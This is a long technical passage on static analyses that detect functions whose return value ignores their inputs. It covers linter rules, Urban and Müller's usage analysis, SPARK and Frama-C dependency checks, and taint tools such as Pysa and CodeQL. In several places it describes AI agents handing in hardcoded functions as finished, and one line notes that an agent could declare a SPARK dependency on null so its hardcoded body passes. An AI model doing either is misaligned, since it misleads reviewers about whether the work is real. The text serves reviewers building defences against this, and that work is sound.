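JetBrains' Java inspection *Method always returns the same value* has two modes. In the editor, it reports only methods that have more than one return statement, have no counterpart in a parent class, and cannot be overridden by a subclass, so it misses both the bare return and the logging version. In batch mode, which a programmer starts by hand for a whole project, it reports any method or family of overriding methods that always returns the same constant, including the bare return.

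It is unclear whether batch mode also covers the logging version. The description would include it, since the method always returns 4.5. But every example returns a literal 0, and MarkLee131's exchange with SonarSource shows that a rule may match less than its description suggests. A related JetBrains inspection, *Method returns per-class constant*, also runs only in batch mode. It covers methods that return a constant which may differ between subclasses, and its description doesn't mention local variables either.

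The evidence is better for fb-contrib, also called sb-contrib, a plugin for the free Java checker SpotBugs. One of its detectors looks for private methods that can return only one constant. fb-contrib's *Class MethodReturnsConstant* lists the detector's internal fields, including a table named `registerConstants` and a field named `returnRegister`. Registers are the slots in which compiled Java code keeps local variables, so the detector appears to record which constant each variable holds and which variable the method returns. If so, it would report the logging version. SpotBugs doesn't come with this detector. As sb-contrib explains, the user has to download the plugin and put it in the right folder.

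The Go tool *unparam* reports unused parameters and results that always have the same value. Developers have to install it separately. Its documentation doesn't cover whether it follows a constant through a variable or needs more than one return.

The table shows what the rules would report for `late_fee`, judging by their documentation. It assumes the function is private and static, or the nearest equivalent, so that exemptions for public or overridable functions don't apply. A dash means no report.

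| Rule | Bare return | Two branches | Logging |
|---|---|---|---|
| SonarSource S3400, Java | reported | – | – |
| SonarSource S3516, Java | – | reported | – |
| PVS-Studio V657, C and C++ | – | reported | – |
| JetBrains, Java, in the editor | – | reported | – |
| JetBrains, Java, in batch mode | reported | reported | unclear |
| fb-contrib, Java | reported | reported | probably reported |
| JetBrains CLion, C and C++ | reported | reported | reported, for whole numbers at least |
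| *unparam*, Go | – | `daily_rate` and the constant result | unclear |
| Pylint W0613, Ruff ARG001, IDE0060 | both parameters | `daily_rate` | – |
| ESLint magic numbers | reported | reported | – |
| Checkstyle magic numbers | reported | reported | reported, unless `fee` is `final` |

### Why the exemptions cover the code sought here

A private, static method is the most favourable case. In ordinary Java, programmers write many methods that are neither, and S3400 ignores most of those. It skips methods that override another method, methods with an annotation (a label such as `@RequestMapping`, which tells a web framework to call the method for certain requests), and methods that a subclass could override. A method escapes that last exemption only if it is `private`, `static` or `final`, or belongs to a record or a final class. So this one gets no report in an ordinary class:

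```java
public double lateFee(int days, double dailyRate) {
    return 4.5;
}
```

Adding `static` would bring it within the rule. SonarSource's example of a violation, `int getBestNumber()`, which contains only `return 12`, has none of the required modifiers, so the rule would not report it either unless its class were final or a record. SonarSource's *C# static code analysis* lists no exemptions for the C# version of S3400, although its example also takes no parameters.

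JetBrains gives the clearest reasons for these exemptions. A method that overrides or implements another may have to return a particular constant under the contract between them, and a method that can be overridden may return something different in a subclass. Suppose the library's program has a general `lateFee` method and a version for children's books, which have no late fees. The children's version should take both arguments and return 0. This constant function is correct, but nothing in its text distinguishes it from a hardcoded result. fb-contrib treats a constant return from a private or static method as dubious because such a method cannot be overridden. The plugin also ignores methods that share a name but take different parameter types, since each may properly return its own constant.

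S3516 lists no such exemptions, and in *Refactor this method to not always return the same value*, Loncar describes a correct method that it flagged. The method overrides one from Spring, a Java framework for web applications. It runs before the application handles a request, stores the visitor's choice of language, and returns `true` to let the request proceed. Every path that doesn't end in an error returns `true`, because the method's useful work is storing that choice. SonarSource agreed that the warning was a false alarm and said its goal was to have none.

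Unused-parameter rules have similar exemptions for a similar reason. A function must accept every parameter its interface prescribes, even those it doesn't need. Microsoft writes that ignoring parameters with underscore names "reduces warning noise", and CA1801 also skipped methods that override others or respond to events. Ruff's rule for class methods exempts those marked as overriding, because removing a parameter could make them incompatible with the parent class.

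According to its documentation, unparam exempts some functions to minimise false positives. It ignores functions that may have to fit an interface and, unless the user sets the `-exported` option, all exported functions, which other packages can call. It also ignores stubs, which are functions that a programmer has set up but not yet filled in, such as those that are empty, only return an error, or "immediately return". The bare-return `late_fee` immediately returns, so unparam treats it as a stub and reports nothing.

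These exemptions suit a programmer who knows which functions are unfinished and doesn't want reminders, but not a reviewer who has received an unfinished function from an agent as finished. Agents often work under the conditions the exemptions cover, because someone else has fixed the function's name and parameters so that tests or other code can call it. In Go, if those callers are in another package, the function has to be exported, and unparam skips exported functions by default.

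A linter can exempt unfinished functions without exempting hardcoded ones. Go's *Analyzer unusedparams* (2023) documents a similar check by the Go developers. It also skips exported functions and those that may have to fit an interface, "to ensure soundness", because other code may require their unused parameters. But the only unfinished functions it skips are those that have an empty body or only call `panic`, which stops the program with an error. Neither kind could pass for a working `late_fee`, because Go won't compile an empty function that is supposed to return a number, and a function that panics fails its first test. The check reports each unused parameter of an unexported function that returns 4.5. For Python, *flake8-unused-arguments*, the plugin Ruff's rules derive from, has a setting that turns off warnings for empty functions.

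## How can an analyser show that a return value does not depend on a parameter?

Unused-parameter rules miss the logging version of `late_fee` because they accept any use of a parameter, even one that cannot affect the returned value. An analyser can catch this case by working backwards from the return statement, keeping a set of the variables that could affect the returned value. If a parameter is not in the set when the analyser reaches the top of the function, the returned value does not depend on it.

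### Backwards from the return

Here is the logging version again:

```python
def late_fee(days, daily_rate):
    fee = 4.5
    log(days, daily_rate)
    return fee
```

The return statement reads `fee`, so the set starts with `fee` alone. The log call cannot change `fee`, so the analyser skips it. At `fee = 4.5`, the analyser removes `fee` from the set because its earlier value no longer matters. It would then add any variables on the right-hand side, but there are none. The set is therefore empty at the top of the function, and the analyser reports that the return value depends on neither parameter.

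The removal step also lets the analyser detect a function that sets its parameter `days = 3` and then returns `days * daily_rate`. The analyser adds both names to the set at the return and removes `days` at the assignment, so it reports `days` even though the returned expression contains it.

The analyser also adds the variables in any condition that decides whether an assignment to a variable in the set runs. In the version that raises the fee from 4.5 to 9 when `days > 30`, this rule puts `days` in the set, and the analyser correctly reports only `daily_rate`.

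Loops make it necessary to repeat the process:

```python
def late_fee(days, daily_rate):
    fee = 0
    step = 1.5
    for _ in range(3):
        fee = fee + step
        step = daily_rate
    return fee
```

Going backwards, the analyser reaches `step = daily_rate` with only `fee` in the set and skips it. The line above, `fee = fee + step`, then adds `step`. Since the loop can run again, the analyser must go through it again, and `step = daily_rate` now adds `daily_rate`. A third pass adds nothing, so the analyser moves on. It is right to keep `daily_rate`, since the fee is 4.5 at a rate of 1.5 and 5.5 at a rate of 2. It is also right to report `days`. The process always ends because each pass can only add variables and a function has a limited number of them.

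Program slicing uses the same idea to find the statements that could affect a chosen value. A backward slice from `return fee` in the logging version contains only `fee = 4.5` and the return itself. The slice alone is useful to a reviewer because it leaves out the code that makes a hardcoded function look as if it does some work.

All of this relies on syntactic dependence, meaning which variables appear in which expressions and conditions. The analyser therefore counts `days` as a dependency when the function returns `4.5 + 0 * days`, and counts `x` as one in a difference such as `y - x` even if the two always cancel out. *Abstract Program Slicing* (2016) compares values instead. It shows that an expression doesn't depend on certain variables by proving that any two states differing only in those variables give the same result, at whatever level of detail the analysis tracks. If the analysis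 tracks only whether a number is odd or even, it finds that `2 * days` does not depend on `days` because the result is always even, although the number itself changes with `days`. Urban and Müller therefore warn that such an analysis can't prove an input unused.

### A definition to check the analyses against

To prove that an analyser's reports are correct, one needs a definition of "unused" that doesn't mention the analyser. Under Urban and Müller's definition, every outcome possible with one value of an unused input is also possible with every other value. In symbols, it looks like this. Let $P$ be the set of all possible runs of a program. For a run $\sigma$, let $\sigma_0(i)$ be the starting value of input $i$ and $\sigma_\omega$ the outcome, which is either the final result or the symbol $\bot$ if the run never ends. Then input $i$ is unused if

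$$\forall \sigma \in P,\; \forall v \neq \sigma_0(i),\; \exists \sigma' \in P:\quad \sigma'_0(i) = v,\quad \sigma'_0(j) = \sigma_0(j) \text{ for all } j \neq i,\quad \sigma'_\omega = \sigma_\omega$$

The exam-grading program from the first section of this reference shows how the definition works. This is the part that comes after the program has read its four inputs, `english`, `math`, `science` and `bonus`, each of which is true or false:

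```python
passing = True                      # line 1
if not english: english = False     # line 2, should set passing
if not math: passing = bonus        # line 3
if not math: passing = bonus        # line 4, should test science
```

The program then prints `passing`. A student who fails mathematics can still pass with a bonus. The table lists the starting values of two of the inputs that can lead to each verdict:

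| Verdict | Values of `science` | Values of `math` |
|---|---|---|
| True | True, False | True, False |
| False | True, False | False |

The program can print either verdict whether or not the student passed science, and the value of `science` never changes which one it prints, so `science` is unused. `math` is used because a student who passed mathematics cannot get the verdict False.

The two columns differ only in whether a run with the value True can end in the verdict False. If an analysis wrongly added such runs for `math`, it would make `math` look unused. Urban and Müller avoid this error by first grouping the runs by outcome, as the table does.

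### Noninterference: some input may matter

Urban and Müller compare three analyses on this program. The simplest comes from work in computer security by Assaf and colleagues. It works forwards through the program and keeps a list of "clean" variables, whose current values don't depend on any input. An assignment makes a variable clean if everything on its right-hand side is clean. If a condition reads a variable that is not clean, every variable assigned in either branch stops being clean.

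Line 1 sets `passing` to a constant, so `passing` is clean. The condition on line 2 reads an input, but the branch assigns only `english`, so `passing` stays clean. The condition on line 3 reads `math` and the branch assigns `passing`, so `passing` is no longer clean, and line 4 doesn't change that. The analysis shows that at least one input may affect the verdict, but not which one.

Running the analysis once for each input, and treating only that input as unclean, solves the problem. In the runs for `english` and `science`, `passing` stays clean to the end, so neither input is used. Urban and Müller consider this approach cumbersome for programs that read large amounts of data. A function with two parameters, such as `late_fee`, would need only two runs.

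### Strongly live variables: science is unused

Compilers use live variable analysis to find out which variables a program may still read before it overwrites them. In the ordinary version, `y = x` counts as a use of `x` even if the program never uses `y`. The "strongly live" version counts it only if `y` is itself strongly live. The rules, going backwards from the output, are:

- At an assignment `x = e`, if `x` is in the set, remove it and add the variables in `e`. If it isn't, change nothing.
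- At an `if`, work out the set for each branch, combine them, and add the variables in the condition.
- At a `while`, do the same, and repeat until the set stops growing.

In the exam program, the set starts with `passing`. Line 4 adds `bonus` from the assignment and `math` from the condition. `passing` stays because the program may skip the branch. Line 3 adds nothing. On line 2, the assignment changes nothing because `english` is not in the set, but the condition adds it. Line 1 removes `passing`, which leaves `english`, `math` and `bonus`. The analysis therefore reports `science` as unused but misses `english`.

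The analysis misses this because its rule for conditions adds their variables even when the branches do not affect the output. The logging version of `late_fee` has a similar problem. A variable counts as strongly live if any statement other than an assignment uses it, and a log call is such a statement. Urban and Müller's small example language has no calls, but an analyser that applied their definition literally would treat both parameters as used.

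### The usage analysis: english and science are unused

The third analysis adds a condition's variables only if one of its branches does something that matters. To keep track of this, it gives every variable one of four values. Urban (2024), in *Static Analysis for Data Science*, a set of lecture slides, explains them in terms of scopes, meaning blocks of code inside one another:

| Value | Meaning |
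|---|---|
| U (used) | used in the current block or one inside it |
| B (below) | used in a block outside the current one |
| W (overwritten) | used outside, but the current block gives it a new value |
| N (not used) | not used |

The values are partially ordered, with N lowest, U highest, and B and W between them, neither above the other. When two branches give a variable different values, the analysis takes the lowest value that is at least as high as both. Merging W with U therefore gives U, and so does merging B with W.

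At the end of the program the output is U and everything else is N. In straight-line code, if an assignment `x = e` sets a variable marked U or B, the variables in `e` become U and `x` becomes W, unless `x` also occurs in `e`. Any other assignment changes nothing. For an `if`, the analysis follows these steps for each branch:

1. Put a copy of the current values on top of a stack, changing each U to B and each W to N.
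2. Go backwards through the branch, applying the assignment rule to the copy.
3. If the copy now contains a U or a W, mark the variables in the condition as U.
4. Take the copy off the stack. Keep its U and W values, and restore all the others from the values underneath.

After step 1 the copy contains no U or W, so any in it at step 3 must come from the branch. The analysis uses this to determine whether the branch matters. A stack is necessary because an `if` can contain another `if`, and each needs its own copy.

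On line 4, this gives:

| Step | Values other than N |
|---|---|
| After line 4 | `passing` U |
| Make the copy | `passing` B |
| Apply `passing = bonus` | `passing` W, `bonus` U |
| Add the condition | `passing` W, `bonus` U, `math` U |
| Combine with the path that skips the branch | `passing` U, `bonus` U, `math` U |

Line 3 is the same statement and leaves these values unchanged. On line 2, the copy marks `passing`, `bonus` and `math` as B. The assignment `english = False` changes nothing, because `english` is N. The copy still has no U or W, so the condition adds nothing and `english` stays N. Finally, line 1 changes `passing` to W. The inputs `math` and `bonus` are U, while `english` and `science` are N, so the analysis reports both inputs that the programmer's mistakes prevent from affecting the result.

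For the logging version of `late_fee`, the usage analysis reports both parameters if only the return value counts as output. For the version that returns 4.5 from both branches of `if days > 30`, it reports only `daily_rate`. Each branch sets the result, so the analysis treats the condition as relevant and marks `days` as U, even though the fee is the same either way. SonarSource's rule S3516, a simple lint rule, does report this function.

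### A list with one ignored element

A program can also ignore part of an input. In another of Urban and Müller's examples, a student passes if fewer than half of their grades are below 4. Python numbers list elements from 0, but the programmer has started the count at 1:

```python
failed = 0
i = 1                     # should be 0
while i < len(grades):
    if grades[i] < 4:
        failed += 1
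    i += 1
passing = 2 * failed < len(grades)
```

An analysis that treats `grades` as a single variable correctly reports it as used but doesn't reveal the error. Urban and Müller therefore divide the list into segments and give each segment its own value. At the end of the program, a single segment, marked N, runs from 0 to the length of the list.

The analysis works backwards through the loop. `grades[i]` determines whether `failed` changes, and `failed` affects the verdict, so the analysis marks element `i` as U and leaves the elements on either side as N. Because of the update `i += 1`, element `i` in the next pass is element `i + 1` in the current one, so the analysis marks that element as U too. Further passes would add `i + 2`, `i + 3` and so on without end, so the analysis uses widening to merge the later segments into one that reaches the end of the list. Just before the loop, the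 elements from `i` onwards are U and those before `i` are N. Since the program sets `i = 1` before the loop, `grades[0]` is unused and the rest may be used.

This works because the program changes `i` in a simple way. If it multiplied `i` by another variable instead, the analysis might establish only that the new value is 0 or 1. It would then have to mark both elements as used and could no longer report the first as unused.

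Errors of this kind have had serious consequences in practice. Urban cites nearly 16,000 Covid-19 cases that were missing from England's figures in 2020, reportedly because a spreadsheet had reached its row limit. Analysing the program's own code might not have revealed the loss, since it came from the spreadsheet software.

### What the proofs cover

Urban and Müller prove that all three analyses are sound when they report an input as unused. If the noninterference analysis ends with a clean output, the program uses none of its inputs. If an input isn't strongly live at the start of the program, or if the usage analysis marks it N, the program doesn't use that input. The analyses can still miss unused inputs, as the strongly live variable analysis does with `english`.

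For the noninterference and usage analyses, the proofs apply only to programs that always finish. Urban and Müller show why with a short loop:

```python
passing = True
while not english:
    english = False
```

If `english` is true, the program skips the loop and the verdict is True. If `english` is false, the loop sets it to false again and never ends. Running forever counts as an outcome under their definition, so the program uses `english`. But the loop never assigns `passing`, so the noninterference analysis leaves `passing` clean and the usage analysis marks `english` as N. Strongly live variable analysis correctly treats `english` as used, because it adds the variables in every loop condition. That rule made it miss the unused `english` in the exam program, but it also makes the analysis sound for programs that may not finish.

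Urban and Müller suggest two ways to repair the usage analysis. It could mark every variable in a loop condition as used, but it would then miss more unused inputs. Or it could run alongside a separate analysis that tries to prove that loops finish, and mark only the variables in the conditions of loops where that proof fails.

The exception does little harm in this example if the goal is to find hardcoded results. The program's only possible verdict is True, so a warning that the verdict ignores `english` would still lead the reviewer to a real fault. The exception matters more when the goal is to show that a program is safe. Urban and Müller propose using their method to prove that a hiring program doesn't use an applicant's gender. In that case, a wrong "unused" result could hide the fact that the program never finishes for some applicants.

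### Random numbers and bundled files

The result of a hardcoded function does not have to be the same on every call. These two versions of `late_fee` take their answers from somewhere other than the parameters:

```python
def late_fee(days, daily_rate):          # random number
    log(days, daily_rate)
    return random.choice([4.5, 6.0])

def late_fee(days, daily_rate):          # bundled file
    log(days, daily_rate)
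    with open("fee.txt") as f:
        return float(f.read())
```

Neither function's result depends on its parameters. An analyser can show this by tracing backwards from the return. In the random version it finds a random choice between two constants, and in the file version it finds the contents of a file with a fixed name. It therefore reports both parameters in each function. Rules that look for constant returns report neither function, because the random version has two possible results and the fee in the file version doesn't appear in the code. Unused-parameter rules don't report them either, because the log calls use the parameters.

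A reviewer who ran the random version twice with different days and got different fees could easily conclude that the fee depends on the function's arguments. The analyser avoids this mistake because it never compares single runs.

An analyser can reach the wrong conclusion if it mishandles values stored outside the function. Suppose the random version called `random.seed(days)` first. The fee would then depend on `days`, because the seed sets the starting point of the random number generator. An analyser that treated every random number as unrelated to earlier calls would wrongly report `days` as unused. To avoid this, it has to treat the generator's state as a variable that `seed` changes and `choice` reads. It has to treat the contents of `fee.txt` the same way if the function writes `days` to that file before reading it. If the function instead uses `days` to choose which file to open,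 the analyser can correctly count `days` as used without knowing what the files contain, because `days` appears in the chain that leads to the result.

A function that returns a value read from a file isn't always faulty. A library might charge everyone the same fee and keep the amount in a settings file so that staff can change it. The analyser proves that the fee doesn't depend on the days or the rate, but a person has to decide whether it should depend on them.

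### Lyra and the port to Infer

Urban and Müller implemented their analyses in Lyra, a prototype for a limited subset of Python without user-defined classes. Urban's documentation, *Lyra*, lists the usage analysis as the default and strongly live variables as a less precise option. The tool requires Python 3.6, which was released in 2016. It shows its results as a control flow graph, with the value of each variable before and after every statement.

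In *Towards Automated Checking of Input Data Usage with Facebook Infer*, Ferreira (2021) adapted the method to Infer, Facebook's static analyser for Java, C, C++ and Objective-C, to find out whether it would work in a tool that companies use. Infer translates all four languages into one intermediate language, but each has its own ways of reading input and producing output, and Ferreira's version supports only Java's. It also replaces the stack with a single set of values and two extra markings, which record that a variable was used or overwritten before the analysis entered a conditional block.

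Ferreira translated Lyra's ten test programs into Java by hand. The programs average 25 lines and include nested conditions and dictionaries. The Infer version gave 16 reports, which Ferreira counted as correct, and it missed no unused inputs. Lyra did equally well and took about 0.08 seconds per program, compared with 0.19 for the Infer version.

The results on real software were very different:

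| Software | Files analysed | Reports | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neo4j Graph Data Science | 40 | 371 | 0 |
| Ananas Desktop | 3 | 25 | 0 |

Ananas Desktop had so few files because the analysis caused an error that stopped the whole program from compiling.

Ferreira found two main causes for the false alarms. One was code from external packages, which the tool could interpret correctly only if someone had added support for it. The other was methods that change an object instead of returning a value, such as this one:

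```java
void setRate(double rate) {
    this.rate = rate;
}
```

The method stores `rate` for later use. But the analysis starts from values that a method returns or prints, and this method returns and prints nothing, so the analysis reports `rate` as unused.

These false alarms are consistent with Urban and Müller's proofs, which assume that the analysis starts from all of a program's outputs, but they show how hard that assumption is to meet in real code. A search for hardcoded results could avoid many of these alarms by checking only functions that return a value, as `late_fee` does. It would still need a safe way to handle calls to unknown code. It could, for instance, assume that the result of a call depends on everything passed to it, which would produce more misses but fewer false alarms.

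Ferreira's tool has the opposite problem with logging, because it counts anything the program prints as output. If `late_fee` logged its arguments with Java's standard print command, the tool would mark both as used and report nothing. Printing is the purpose of some programs, including the exam grader, but a tool that looks for hardcoded return values has to start from the return value alone.

Ferreira deliberately chose packages by experienced programmers, who may have left few unused inputs to find. The lack of real errors in those 43 files is therefore weak evidence of how many the tool would find in code written by AI agents.

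### Tools still under development

The original project has not produced a maintained version of Lyra's unused-input check. *Lyra* now refers to a wider research programme, whose current projects deal with the fairness of machine-learning models and with data science notebooks. *PYRA* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues) describes a newer tool based on Lyra's code. It looks for 16 kinds of questionable data science code, such as a line plot of categories that have no natural order, but not for unused input. Research on the underlying question has continued. For example, *Quantitative Input Usage Static Analysis* (Mazzucato, Campion and Urban, 2024) presents an analysis that estimates how much each input affects a result.

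For other languages, there are maintained tools that answer much the same question. SPARK, a version of the Ada language for software that has to be highly reliable, lets a programmer declare which inputs each output depends on. For the late fee, the declaration would be:

```ada
function Late_Fee (Days : Integer; Daily_Rate : Float) return Float
  with Depends => (Late_Fee'Result => (Days, Daily_Rate));
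```

According to AdaCore's *Subprogram Contracts*, GNATprove checks that a subprogram's outputs depend on its inputs as declared. A body that only returns 4.5 does not match a declaration that the result depends on an input.

The check is most useful if the person who orders the function writes the declaration and the agent writes only the body. An agent that wrote both could declare that the fee depends on `null`, SPARK's notation for no inputs, and a hardcoded body would match. A reviewer could still see from the declaration alone that the fee ignores its inputs. AdaCore's *How to Write Subprogram Contracts* explains that if nobody writes a declaration, GNATprove generates one, assuming that every output depends on every input. A declaration generated this way cannot expose an ignored parameter.

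SPARK's tools also look for statements that run but have no effect on any output, which AdaCore's *Flow Analysis* calls ineffective statements. In the exam program, `english = False` is one. A warning about it would show the programmer the mistaken line, whereas a report that `english` is unused would only identify the input.

Frama-C, an analysis platform for C, has a plug-in called From that computes functional dependencies between a function's inputs and outputs, according to Frama-C's *Module Db.From*. For each function, the plug-in lists the inputs that the result may come from, so the result ignores any parameter missing from the list. Frama-C's *Eva manual* for version 33 has a section on verifying such dependencies. The dependencies hold only "for the executions that terminate", according to sample output that Debian distributes with Frama-C's source code, and the usage analysis has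 the same limit.

The same sample includes the function `sf`. The From analysis lists two inputs for its result, but Frama-C's value analysis, which computes the values each variable can hold, finds that `sf` can only return 0 in this test program. The dependency list alone gives no indication that the result is constant.

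## Does taint analysis answer the same question?

Taint analysis tracks whether data from chosen places in a program can reach other chosen places. This is similar to asking whether a parameter affects a return value, but the answers can differ. Even if a taint tool finds no path from the parameter to the return value, the parameter may still affect the result through a condition or through a call the tool could not follow. Taint analysis is still a practical option for reviewers because many widely used security checkers already include it.

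### Sources, sinks and sanitisers

According to *Taint analysis*, the documentation for the code checker Semgrep, untrusted data starts at a source and spreads through assignments and function calls. Semgrep reports a finding if the data reaches a vulnerable function, called a sink. Data no longer counts as tainted once it has passed through a sanitiser, which is code that checks the data or makes it safe.

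Suppose the library's website lets staff search for a borrower:

```python
name = request.GET["name"]                                  # source
query = "SELECT * FROM loans WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
database.execute(query)                                     # sink
```

The website's user chooses `name`, so it is tainted. `query` contains `name`, so it becomes tainted too, and the tool reports that `query` reaches the database. The user could type database commands instead of a name. A function that neutralised the quotation marks in `name` would be a sanitiser.

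### Turning the analysis round

A reviewer can look for hardcoded results by marking each parameter as a source and the return value as the sink, then listing the functions in which the tool finds no path. The logging version of `late_fee` appears on the list because both parameters reach only the log, not the return value. Like tracing backwards from the return, this search misses that `days` has no effect in `return 4.5 + 0 * days`.

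A security tool that fails to track tainted data misses a vulnerability, but the same error makes a correct function look hardcoded when the search is for outputs that ignore their inputs.

The reviewer also has to turn off the sanitisers. A security rule might count conversion to a whole number as a sanitiser, since a whole number cannot contain a database command. The tool would then find no tainted path from `days` in `return int(days) * daily_rate`, although the fee depends on it. In *User-Input Dependence Analysis via Graph Reachability*, Scholz, Zhang and Cifuentes (2008) say their method differs from taint analysis in having no sanitisers. They add that some taint analysers assume data is clean after any procedure call.

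### Conditions and loops

Many taint tools follow only explicit flows. This function defeats them:

```python
def status(days):
    return "late" if days > 0 else "on time"
```

Nothing copies `days` into either constant, so an explicit-flow tool reports it as unused, although the function is correct.

Scholz and colleagues point out the same gap in Perl, whose built-in taint mode tracks data while a program runs. Perl stops a program that copies a user's 0 or 1 into a second variable and passes that variable to a system command, but it doesn't stop one that uses an `if` to give the second variable the same value.

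Results that a program calculates can have the same problem:

```python
def late_fee(days, daily_rate):
    fee = 0
    for _ in range(days):
        fee = fee + daily_rate
    return fee
```

This returns the right fee for any whole number of days. But `days` only controls how many times the loop runs, so an explicit-flow tool reports it as unused.

Ignoring conditions is reasonable for many security checks, because a person who can only choose between "late" and "on time" cannot insert a database command. A search for hardcoded results has to account for conditions, because choosing between results is a normal way for a function to use its input.

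### Calls the tool cannot follow

Suppose a correct `late_fee` returns `money.multiply(days, daily_rate)`, where `money` is an external package. A tool without the package's code must make an assumption about what `multiply` does with its arguments, and two well-known tools make opposite ones.

CodeQL is GitHub's engine for searching and analysing code. GitHub's *Modeling data flow in Go libraries* explains that CodeQL does not examine the source code of a Go program's external packages and by default assumes that no data flows through their functions. Unless someone has written a model of `multiply`, the reversed search reports the correct `late_fee` as hardcoded.

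Pysa, Meta's taint analyser for Python, is part of the type checker Pyre. Pyre's *Advanced Topics* explains that Pysa assumes an unknown function passes taint from its arguments to its return value. Pysa therefore finds a path in the correct `late_fee`. It also finds one if an agent returns `money.flat_fee(days)` and `flat_fee` ignores its argument, so it misses that hardcoded result. Pysa's default is still the better one here because it doesn't create false reports.

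Other defaults in Pysa do. It assumes that functions don't change their arguments, so it would find no path in this correct version:

```python
def add_fee(fees, amount):
    fees.append(amount)

def late_fee(days, daily_rate):
    fees = []
    add_fee(fees, days * daily_rate)
    return fees[0]
```

The option `--infer-argument-tito` makes Pysa follow such changes, but can make the analysis much slower. Pysa also has limited ability to follow values through global variables because it analyses functions in parallel, according to Pyre's *Debugging False Positives and False Negatives*.

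Dynamic dispatch, in which the type of an object decides which version of a method runs, can also break a path. If Pysa can't determine the type of `runner`, it can't identify the code that `runner.run(x)` executes, so it misses any sink inside. This matters less when the sink is the caller's return value, since Pysa treats the unknown method as passing its arguments through to its result. When Pysa can determine only the parent class, it checks every subclass's version of the method. Users can switch this off for methods with many versions, but Pysa may then miss real paths.

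Reflection lets a program choose a method by name while it runs, as in `getattr(money, name)(days, daily_rate)`. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026) surveys 246 static security analysers, and 21 of the papers list reflection or similar dynamic features as a limitation. The real number is probably higher, because 147 of the papers discuss no limitations.

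### Noninterference counts conditions

Noninterference analysis avoids the mistake with `status` because it counts implicit flows. Its rules go back to Denning and Denning's work of the 1970s.

These rules check a program for a property that Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982, in *Security Policies and Security Models*. If the rules find no flow from a parameter to the result, changing the parameter cannot change the result, provided that the analysis covers every call and the program always finishes, as in Urban and Müller's proofs.

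Cousot derives both kinds of analysis from a single definition of dependence. Let $D$ be the set of pairs $(x, y)$ in which variable $y$ depends on the starting value of $x$, and let $T$ be the inputs one wants to track. The variables that depend on a tracked input are

$$\{\,y \mid \exists x \in T :\; (x, y) \in D\,\}$$

$T$ holds the untrusted inputs in taint analysis and the secret inputs in noninterference. To find a hardcoded result, one puts a single parameter in $T$ and checks whether the return value is missing from the resulting set. In principle, all three are the same problem. In practice, many taint tools leave pairs out of $D$ because they ignore conditions, while the Dennings' rules add extra pairs.

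The table shows what this does to reports about `days`:

| Function | Depends on `days`? | Explicit flows only | Explicit and implicit flows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging version | no | reported, correctly | reported, correctly |
| `return 4.5 + 0 * days` | no | missed | missed |
| 4.5 from both branches of `if days > 30` | no | reported, correctly | missed |
| `status`, "late" or "on time" | yes | reported, wrongly | no report, correctly |
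| Loop over `range(days)` | yes | reported, wrongly | no report, correctly |

The explicit-flow tool gets the third function right only because it ignores the branch condition. It would give the same report if the branches returned 4.5 and 9. Telling those two cases apart requires analyzing the values or writing a proof that compares two runs.

### Function summaries

In a large program, following long chains of calls afresh for every caller would take too long, so many analysers store a summary of each function. The summary can record whether an argument can reach the return value. These summaries are the most useful part of a taint tool for a reviewer, because a function whose summary lists no flow from an argument to the return value may have a hardcoded result.

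Pyre's *Implementation Details* describes how Pysa calculates its summaries. Each one records which arguments reach a sink, which sources the function returns, and which arguments pass their taint to the return value. Pyre calls the last of these "taint in taint out", or TITO. Take two functions:

```python
def multiply(a, b):
    return a * b

def late_fee(days, daily_rate):
    return multiply(days, daily_rate)
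```

Pysa analyses `multiply` and records that both arguments reach its return value. It then uses that summary to record the same for `late_fee`. Whenever a summary changes, Pysa analyses the function's callers again, and it stops when a whole round changes no summaries. Pysa finds TITO entries without hand-written models, so a user who wants only these entries doesn't have to declare every parameter a source.

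Pyre's *Exploring Taint Models Interactively* describes a script that loads the summaries Pysa has saved (307,120 in its example) and prints the summary for any function the user names. An argument that reaches the return value has a TITO entry labelled `LocalReturn`. The documented commands search by function name and filter by kind of taint, but none of them lists functions without a TITO entry, so a reviewer would have to write a short program to find those.

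Such a program has to handle missing entries carefully. SkillsMP's *pysa-json-models*, a description of the file format, explains that Pysa omits empty fields, so a function with no path from any argument has no `tito` field. The reviewer also has to check the `modes` field, where "Obscure" marks a function about which Pysa had too little information and "SkipAnalysis" marks one that Pysa was told not to analyse. If a function has either mode, a missing entry doesn't mean that Pysa looked for a path and found none.

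The format also lets a TITO entry specify which part of the result an argument reaches. For `return {"fee": 4.5, "days": days}`, Pysa should record a path from `days` to the "days" field only, which would show that the fee does not come from `days`. But if a function fills too many fields, Pysa merges them and treats the whole result as tainted.

CodeQL uses summaries mainly for code outside the user's repository. In GitHub's *Customizing library models for Java and Kotlin*, each summary is a row in a table. For the Java method `concat`, which joins two pieces of text, one row records a flow to the return value from the original text, and another records a flow to the return value from the argument. People write some rows and tools generate others. GitHub's *CodeQL Summarize*, for example, generates them from code CodeQL has already processed.

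CodeQL can also explicitly record "no flow", using a neutral model. Users can query all of these models directly. GitHub's *Class Make::Public::MakeNeutralCallable::NeutralCallable* documents a ready-made class for finding them and distinguishing hand-written entries from generated ones.

But a neutral model is weak evidence that a function ignores its arguments. GitHub's guide defines a neutral model in one place as meaning no flow through a method, and in another as covering values with "only a minor impact" on the analysis. Its example is `Instant.now`, which returns the current time and takes no arguments. A newly written `late_fee` would normally have no row, since CodeQL can read its code. The reviewer would instead write a query that looks for a path from each parameter to the return value and lists the functions that have no such path.

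### Adding conditions to the graph

Scholz and colleagues at Sun Microsystems built an analysis that follows conditions and is fast enough for large programs. They wanted to know which bugs in C programs an attacker could trigger through user input, so they could focus their bug checker on those.

Their analysis uses LLVM, a compiler framework that represents programs in static single assignment form. In this form, each variable receives a value at only one place in the code, so a variable that the programmer assigns twice becomes two variables. Here is the version of `late_fee` that raises the fee after thirty days:

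```text
fee1  = 4.5
late1 = days1 > 30
if late1:  fee2 = 9.0
fee3  = phi(fee1, fee2)
return fee3
```

The "phi" line selects `fee2` if the program has just run that assignment, and `fee1` otherwise. It does not mention `late1`, so a tool that follows only the names on each right-hand side finds no path from `days1` to `fee3`. Scholz and colleagues add the condition:

```text
fee3  = phi(fee1, fee2; late1)
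```

The analysis then draws a graph with an arrow from each value to every value that uses it. There is now a path from `days1` through `late1` to `fee3`, but none from `daily_rate` to `fee3`. One search of the graph finds everything a given input can reach, in time proportional to the number of nodes and arrows. Scholz and colleagues prove that this search gives the same result as applying their flow rules along every path through the program.

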